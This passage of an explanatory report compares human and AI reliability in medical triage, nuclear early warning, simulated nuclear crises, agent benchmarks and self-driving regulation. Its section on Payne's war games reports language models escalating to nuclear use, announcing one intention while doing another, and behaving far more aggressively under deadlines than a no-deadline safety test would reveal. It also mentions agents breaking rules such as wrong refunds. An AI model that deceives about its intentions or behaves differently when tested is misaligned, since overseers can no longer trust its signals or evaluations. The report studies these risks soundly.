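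In the human test most like the one for ChatGPT Health, 69 Swiss triage nurses each rated 30 written cases (*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*).

| | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss triage nurses, all cases | 59.6% | 26.8% | 13.6% |
| ChatGPT Health, all vignettes with one correct level | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

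By this comparison, ChatGPT Health was slightly more accurate than the nurses and much less likely to underestimate urgency. But the nurses used a five-level scale, which gave them more chances to be wrong, and they assessed different cases. ChatGPT Health's overall figure also doesn't reveal its poor results on the asthma attack, just as a good crash record may not reveal trouble with road works.

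Telephone triage is closer to what a chatbot does, because the clinician cannot see the patient. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, in which physicians reviewed 1,294 recorded calls in Denmark, found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3 per cent of calls handled by general practitioners and 3.7 per cent of those handled by nurses with decision software. Staff at Dutch call centres did much worse in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, underestimating urgency in 41 per cent of calls from people secretly playing patients. They averaged 21 per cent of the agreed standard for asking the required questions. These callers presented moderate or minor problems, however, and the paper notes that such staff respond very accurately to highly urgent ones.

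None of these studies tested people on the same emergencies as ChatGPT Health, so they cannot show whether people or ChatGPT Health are safer. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a patient whom a nurse under-triages usually waits near clinicians who may notice if they get worse, while a patient whom a chatbot tells to see a doctor tomorrow may be at home alone.

### OpenAI's response and newer models

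OpenAI objected to the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for making a recommendation from a single message. It also says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

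The objection to the format is reasonable, and the replication supports it. The disclaimer is a weaker defence, because OpenAI itself advertises better recognition of when somebody may need urgent care. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people will use the chatbot this way whether or not it is meant for that.

In June, OpenAI reported that answers from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, missed fewer warning signs and referrals than answers written by physicians, as judged by other physicians. The physicians who wrote answers had unlimited time and internet access, which makes this a demanding comparison. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the test questions as representative health conversations, and probably few of them involve emergencies. In July the company began offering the health features to adults throughout the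 United States, with GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, so the January results are out of date as a measure of the current product.

Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing and lung problems. In the high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With only 50 answers, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate of under-triage in such scenarios could be from about 2 to 19 per cent. No independent group appears to have tested the version OpenAI released in July on the original asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes.

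## Nuclear false alarms and simulated nuclear crises

A false alarm about a nuclear attack could be as disastrous as a missed attack, whereas in medicine an unnecessary alarm usually does less harm than a missed emergency. A government that believed the false alarm might fire at a country that had not attacked. No warning crew has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody can measure how often people or machines would recognise one.

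### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The computers reported that a satellite had seen an American nuclear missile take off, and then reported four more. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that the system gave the alert its "highest" level of reliability. His job was to check such warnings and report them to his superiors. He told them that the system had malfunctioned, although he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

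Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. His training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Radar and telescopes had also not confirmed the launches, as Korducki (2025) notes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. Soviet radars could detect warheads only above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to give about 30. So even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first half of the flight. The small number of missiles was better evidence, but it depended on an assumption about American war plans that no sensor could verify.

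Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, trace the alarm to sunlight. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to keep reflected sunlight out of its sensors. But near the autumn equinox, the sun lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana, and high clouds there probably reflected sunlight into the sensors. The system, which was conventional automation, mistook the reflections for hot missile exhaust. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned a second satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

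People dispute what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, although popular accounts often say that he saved the world. The BBC article describes retaliation as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Bruce Blair, a specialist in Cold War nuclear strategy, also thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide.

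Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disagrees. "Nobody would've launched anything based on that information," he told Korducki. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and several higher command centres would have assessed this one. Even then, he says, Soviet leaders would have fired only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's account seems more convincing because it describes the actual procedure, though frightened leaders might not have followed it. He still thinks Petrov showed courage in contradicting a computer system that his superiors were very proud of.

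Petrov's case is also a poor guide to how well people do in general. He later said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty. He was right once, on a judgement he considered close to a coin toss, which is too little evidence to estimate anyone's reliability.

### Why most alarms of a rare event are false

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it went off. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given night, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a night without one, then

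chance that an alarm is real = *ad* / [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

This table uses invented numbers for a very good detector. It catches 99 of 100 attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, or about once every three years.

| Chance of an attack on a given night | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

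The detector is equally good in every row, but the justified confidence in an attack varies by a factor of 500. A label such as "highest reliability" can describe how closely a signal resembles a missile launch, but the chance of an attack also depends on the number in the left-hand column.

No data set can supply the chance of an attack on a given night. Nobody has attacked Russia with nuclear missiles in the roughly 15,800 nights since Petrov's alarm. By the rule of three, this record rules out an average chance above about one in 5,300 per night. At that limit, an alarm from the invented detector would be real about 16 per cent of the time, but the record fits far smaller chances just as well. The limit is also for an average over mostly calm years, so it is a poor guide to a night during a crisis. In 1983 Soviet leaders were seriously worried about an American attack, and Soviet fighters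 had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks before the alarm.

Details of the alarm can greatly change the probability that an attack is real. Suppose that one in 50 real attacks would begin with only a handful of missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then be 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, and would lower a 50 per cent chance of attack to about 4 per cent. Petrov seems to have reasoned in roughly this way. But the one-in-50 figure is another guess about how an enemy would behave, and the same reasoning would have misled him if the United States had started with five missiles.

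A learned system would have the same problem. It could learn from test launches what a missile's exhaust looks like, but it would have no examples of real attacks. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every night since 1983, so accuracy on past data cannot show whether a system would recognise a real attack. Practice does not solve this for people either. The radiologists in the mammography experiment missed more cancers when cancers were rare, and an officer who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a real one.

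### What AI could add to early warning

The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could combine data from many sensors and so raise fewer false alarms. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the case that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders more time to think.

A second sensor could make alarms much more reliable. Suppose the chance of an attack is again one in 100,000 per night, and the invented detector is paired with an equally good sensor that fails for unrelated reasons. Both would raise a false alarm on the same night only once in a million nights. If the system sounded an alarm only when both sensors agreed, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. The system would also miss slightly more attacks, about two in 100 instead of one.

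Combining two sensors works only if they fail independently. If one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second, the chance that a joint alarm was real would fall to about 47 per cent. Software that merges the two signals could be such a shared cause. The second Soviet satellite was a good remedy because sunlight could not trigger false alarms in both at once, but it would not have helped against an error in a program that processed both images.

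Horowitz and colleagues explain why AI might fail in the unusual cases that matter. Rule-based systems often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Neural networks can misidentify manipulated data with high confidence, and an enemy has a strong motive to manipulate data. In 1983 the Soviet satellites had been part of the command system for less than a year, so the data for training a system might well have included no examples of sunlight reflected at the equinox. But by 2000 the Russians had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena, and a system trained on those would probably have handled sunlight much better.

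People can also trust a warning system too much, as pilots sometimes trust cockpit automation. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft after their automated radar systems gave false signals. The crews had the final say over firing in both cases. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot operators. People can also trust a system too little, because they lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing either make a mistake. An accurate system would not help an officer who had stopped believing it.

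No public test appears to have compared a learned early-warning system with human crews, so weighing these arguments is a matter of judgement. Second sensors and better filtering seem worth having. Letting software act on their output is much harder to defend, because nobody can measure how often it would be wrong.

Governments may also automate to make sure they can retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country to accept more risk if it fears that a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to guard against this. Once switched on, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership. A reflection like the one in 1983 was very unlikely to trigger it, because it required signs of an explosion, not just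 a missile warning.

Automation might also make a threat more believable, since a machine does not hesitate. In survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, Schwartz and Horowitz found some, though inconsistent, evidence that people took automated nuclear threats more seriously. If so, a government would benefit from giving up control even if its system were no more accurate than a human crew.

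### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

An early-warning system has to determine whether an attack is happening, but leaders in a crisis also have to decide what to do. Several researchers have tested large language models on that decision by having them act as leaders or their advisers.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out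 nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, meaning one on the other country's homeland. The numbers in the next table are calculated from Payne's percentages and cover each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
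|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear action with a more extreme one. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, so they may also account for some of the tactical nuclear use.

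The models discussed nuclear weapons mostly as tools for gaining an advantage. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but went further than it announced once nuclear weapons were involved. In one game, it wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic attack on the same turn. GPT-5.2 described a nuclear strike as "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation's accident rule turned it into all-out war. No model made even a minor concession. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 7 per cent of all choices.

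GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With one, it used them in all eight and won six. A safety test without deadlines would have made it look much more restrained than it was. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from other differences between the scenarios, but a change this large is a good reason to test models under several kinds of pressure.

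The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models played leaders with set biographies, one of whom was unpredictable and willing to take risks, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. These games are good evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when that helps them win a game, but much weaker evidence that a model advising a real government would recommend using them.

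### Why a second test found so little nuclear use

A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), produced very different results. It put 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to recommend one of five options to a real country: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

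Part of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Payne counted games, which averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games that long would include nuclear use at least once. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design, because in the benchmark models answer a single question and no winner is declared.

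The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a government that asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same kind of answer again.

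The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. Across all the models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias, since some countries do threaten early use. Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether experts would have recommended nuclear threats more or less often than the models.

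### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can make it much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries in a 14-day simulated crisis. They scored each action from −2 (for a step such as opening peace talks) to 60 (for nuclear escalation) and ran ten games under each condition.

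| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of an unwanted response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions across the ten games fell from about six to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

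A test of one small model does not fully support that conclusion. The model was deliberately chosen as a hard case because it had little safety training, but larger models may respond differently. Reducing randomness makes a model favour its most likely answers, so a model that usually recommends force could recommend it more consistently. The score also measures only escalation, so it does not show whether the calmer countries protected their interests or invited an attack by holding back, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without deadlines.

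If fifty words of instructions can make a model less likely to escalate, other words can probably make it more likely to. In the benchmark, sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4. Three of the eight models showed a significant increase, and none showed a significant decrease.

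### Comparing the models with people

Only one of these experiments compared models directly with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. But the scenario had no nuclear options, and the models are now more than two years old.

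The models were also poor at imitating a group of people under pressure. Lamparth and colleagues had them simulate the players' discussion and found that it kept up a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions. These failures matter if governments want to use models to predict how a real team would behave, because disagreement within the team can change the outcome.

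Human players can also escalate to nuclear use in simulations. History News Network mentions a war game that an American defence research centre ran three months before Petrov's alarm to study how a nuclear war might begin. By later accounts, the players failed to keep the war limited, and it ended in a full nuclear exchange. A single game cannot provide a rate to compare with Payne's 95 per cent.

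Real crises are also a poor comparison. The only wartime use of nuclear weapons was in 1945, against a country that had none. Nuclear-armed countries have had dangerous confrontations since then, but none has ended in nuclear use. Leaders in those crises could have died in a war they started, a risk that players in a game don't face. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also points out that luck may partly explain why real crises haven't ended in nuclear use, and that leaders' restraint might fail under pressures they haven't yet faced.

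The games therefore cannot show whether a model would make better or worse nuclear decisions than a president. But they show that a model's advice can depend on chance, a deadline or a sentence in the prompt, which is reason enough not to rely on it in a crisis, regardless of what a human adviser would have said.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises cover the final decision, but software could still shape the evidence and options that reach the person making it. Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning system because he could see that it had reported only five missiles. An officer who saw only a combined score for the likelihood of an attack would not have that clue.

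## Whether general AI models succeed every time

In the nuclear benchmark and the tests of medical advice, some models gave different answers when researchers repeated the same question. An average score does not show this, because a model can score 97 per cent either by failing occasionally on any case or by failing every time on a few cases.

If a model is given the same case ten times and each run independently has a 3 per cent chance of failure, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74 per cent. If the model instead always fails on the same 3 per cent of cases and never on the others, it answers 97 per cent of cases correctly all ten times.

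| Pattern of errors | Right on one run | Right ten times in a row on the same case | Right by majority vote of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 74% | 99.7% |
| Half random, half fixed | 97% | 84% | 98.4% |
| Fixed on certain cases | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Fixed errors give the best ten-run result, but they are not always safer. A patient whose illness is one the model always gets wrong will get the wrong advice however often they ask. But testers can find fixed errors more easily, because they recur, and can then avoid using the model for those cases. If someone has ten different cases chosen at random, the model gets all ten right about 74 per cent of the time, whatever the pattern of errors.

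### Four measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to measure the reliability of AI agents. These are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. The Princeton researchers defined 12 measures under four headings, with scores from 0 to 1:

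- Consistency is how similar an agent's behaviour is from run to run. The researchers run each task five times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs, its outcome score is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 when all five runs agree and 0.36 when one differs. They average this equally with the similarity of the agent's steps and the steadiness of its costs.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. The disturbances are tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent that falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9.
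- Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is after each task. The penalty is the squared difference between its confidence and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Confidence of 90 per cent costs 0.01 if the agent was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. The score is 1 minus the average penalty.
- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those breaches. An AI model judges the breaches and rates their severity from 0.25 to 1.

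The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. By their formula, an agent that caused a catastrophe in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 for safety.

### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent might change a booking or issue a refund. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

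Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. Most coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but some were sensitive to a simple rewording of their instructions. Safety improved more clearly, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Their most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

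The consistency formula may account for some of the slow progress. An agent that fails a task all five times gets a perfect 1 for outcome consistency, while one that has improved enough to solve it four times out of five gets 0.36. This could also partly explain why smaller models often scored at least as well as larger ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find more ways to solve a task. Steady costs and similar steps also matter less in an emergency than a correct result. But outcome consistency was low for all the models, including those that were good at the tasks, so the formula alone does not explain the finding.

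The study is also limited because it used only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark and only 26 customer service tasks. The ICML conference version corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

No published results on these 12 measures appear to cover the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in autumn 2026. But in *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested many of these models on a simpler kind of reliability. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, in 136 families of four. Each family tests the same skill with slightly different questions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

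Each model answered every question six times. To score a family of four questions strictly, four of the six answers to each question are drawn at random, and the score is the chance that all 16 are right. One wrong answer lowers the score sharply, because if five of the six answers to a question are right, there is only a one in three chance that the four drawn are all right.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all 16 |
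|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96 to 98 per cent on one try but averaged 86 per cent on the strict score. They would have averaged about 60 per cent if their errors had been random (0.969 to the 16th power), and about 88 per cent if each model had always failed the same questions (0.969 to the fourth). The actual average is close to the second figure, so these models mostly failed the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about a dozen questions nearly every time and almost never failed the others. Weaker models' errors varied more from run to run. Across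 all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model always failed and half to variation between runs.

These results also suggest that reliability can improve faster than it did in the Princeton study. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the strict measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than Fable 5.1. Better accuracy alone raises the strict score, but GPT-6.2 Astra was also more consistent than GPT-6 Astra. The gap between the share of questions answered correctly at least once in four tries and the share answered correctly all four times shrank from 3.1 points to 0.4. But answering one question is much simpler than completing a long task with tools, so the Princeton finding may still hold for agents.

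One AI model classified 73 per cent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second classified 72 per cent that way. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Partly hidden objects often caused mistakes. Pictures appeared in 58 per cent of the questions, so the tested models' error rate on those questions was at least about twice their rate on text-only questions.

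Extra reasoning did little to improve the models' performance on vision tasks. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors resemble the trouble Boeing 747 pilots had when an emergency they had practised for occurred in an unfamiliar form.

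Models fail less often in everyday use than on these questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel got it wrong in four tries. Sixteen of the 18 models they later tested came out after they had finished writing the questions, so they could not have chosen questions to target those models. However, the newer models may share weaknesses with the panel.

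### People make mistakes on them too

Four people answered the original question in each family using only pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept the family only if at least three of them were right. People's answers were correct 80.3 per cent of the time across all 315 candidate questions, and 90.8 per cent of the time in the families that were kept. A reviewer attributed nearly all the mistakes to the people rather than to faulty questions. The best models therefore beat the average participant on a single try, although the questions were supposed to be easy for people and earlier models had failed them.

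Nobody gave the same people the same questions repeatedly or tested them on the variants, so there is no human strict score. If the variants are as hard for people as the originals, the average participant could score at most 91 per cent, because nobody can be right 16 times out of 16 more often than they are right once. Under the same assumption, the score would be about 68 per cent if people's errors were fixed to particular questions and about 21 per cent if their errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score of 92.4 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points, is therefore probably at least as high as the average participant's. Most of the other models' scores could be higher or lower than the average participant's.

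Those participants had no special training and nothing at stake, so their results are weak evidence about nurses or pilots. A fairer test would give professionals the same cases again some weeks later, slightly reworded and mixed in with their ordinary work. Models may be inconsistent, but without results from such a test, we cannot tell whether they are less consistent than the people who do the job now.

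People and models also make different mistakes. On the candidate questions, people did best on vision (84 per cent) and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76 per cent). The models, tested on the final questions, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 83 per cent on vision and 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

### When voting helps

When a model's answers are inconsistent, running it several times and taking the majority answer removes most random errors, but cannot correct an error that the model makes on every run.

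Voting would barely improve the accuracy of GPT-6.2 Astra on these questions, because it was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try and right at least once in four tries on only 97.9 per cent of questions. GPT-6 Luna, whose answers varied much more, could gain several percentage points.

Asking models from different companies is a better idea, but their errors are not independent either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 of the family's 89 failed runs. A fault shared across a robotaxi fleet affects only one company's cars, whereas models from three companies shared these weaknesses.

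A person may be a more useful check on a model than another model, because people and models get different questions wrong. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 original questions, and at least one model failed at least once on 60 of those 86. But having a person check every answer would remove much of the benefit of using a model, so it matters whether the model can identify which cases a person needs to check.

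### Knowing when to hand over

For a handover to work, a model has to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Good calibration, where stated confidence matches the actual success rate, is not enough. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and always reports 97 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to identify the 3 per cent of answers that need checking. It would still score 0.97 for predictability in the Princeton study.

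Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a model is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The chatbots that missed psychiatric emergencies while stating high confidence had the same weakness, which in those cases could lead to someone's death.

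A model can also hand over by saying that it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on 3,000 factual questions from fields such as health, law and engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the firm's hallucination rate, here called the guessing rate, as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined.

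In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate does not mean that most of its answers were wrong, and only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the facts right.

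The next table shows these rates as results out of 100 questions, calculated from the firm's published scores. The firm's announcement doesn't include an accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the model's guessing rate and rank imply at least 12 wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
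| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Suppose an expert who is always right takes over every question in the last column. With Gemini 4 Argon, the expert would answer 50 questions, and two wrong answers would remain. With Claude Fable 5.2, the expert would answer nine questions, and 12 wrong answers would remain. Gemini is therefore safer here, even though it answers fewer questions correctly on its own, provided the expert has time for 50 questions. If not, a queue builds up, as it did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

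The guessing rate depends on which questions the firm asks. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15 per cent on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It fell to 4 per cent after the firm removed questions that had become too easy, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Developers can also change the rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 per cent, down from its predecessor's 92. The rate then rose to 59 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. An update that improves a model's knowledge can therefore also raise its guessing rate, and anyone relying on the model to hand over when it doesn't know the answer would need to test each new version.

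There is less evidence on whether models express doubt about what they see. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged in 39 per cent of the failures that an AI judge examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures cannot show whether hedging is a useful warning.

### From test questions to emergencies

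None of these tests involves a safety-critical task, so applying their results to one is an inference, which is strongest when the task needs the same skill. A model that miscounts partly hidden keys in a picture might well miscount people in smoke, and one that changes its answer when a question is reworded may do the same when two patients describe the same pain differently. In Bean's study, participants who described the symptoms of a brain bleed differently got opposite advice.

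The inference is weaker for systems that engineers build and test for one job. Waymo's software is also a learned system, but it uses several kinds of sensor and has had years of training on one task. It has an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles, and driving that far requires a vast number of correct judgements about what is on the road. The failures of general models on pictures of mugs and neon signs therefore do not set a limit on what learned systems can do.

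How reliable a model must be also depends on how much supervision it has. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, even a model that answered all 544 of the Google questions correctly could have a true failure rate of one in 180 on similar questions. Tests of this size can give good reason to reject a model for unsupervised work but are far too small to justify approving one.

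## Why average human competence may be too low a bar for deployment

Regulators have to decide how good a machine must be before they let it work without supervision. Average human performance is the easiest standard to measure, and most claims that a machine is "safer than people" rely on it. But the United Nations and Britain have both chosen the stricter standard of a competent and careful driver for self-driving cars.

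### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards voted for two sets of automated driving rules, which share most of their technical content. Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, which approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each of these countries decides for itself whether to write the template into national law.

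Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Both sets of rules require automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also create no unreasonable risk, which seems to be a separate test. A car could crash less often than a careful driver and still fail the second test if it had a dangerous fault that its maker could easily have corrected.

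The rules give no numerical definition of the competent and careful driver. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the idea. They may simulate a reference driver, list the behaviours of a good one, or combine the two, and no method is preferred. This flexibility makes sense for vehicles that do very different jobs, but two companies could choose reference drivers of different skill. The UN working party was still revising the guidance in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

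### Britain's draft safety principles

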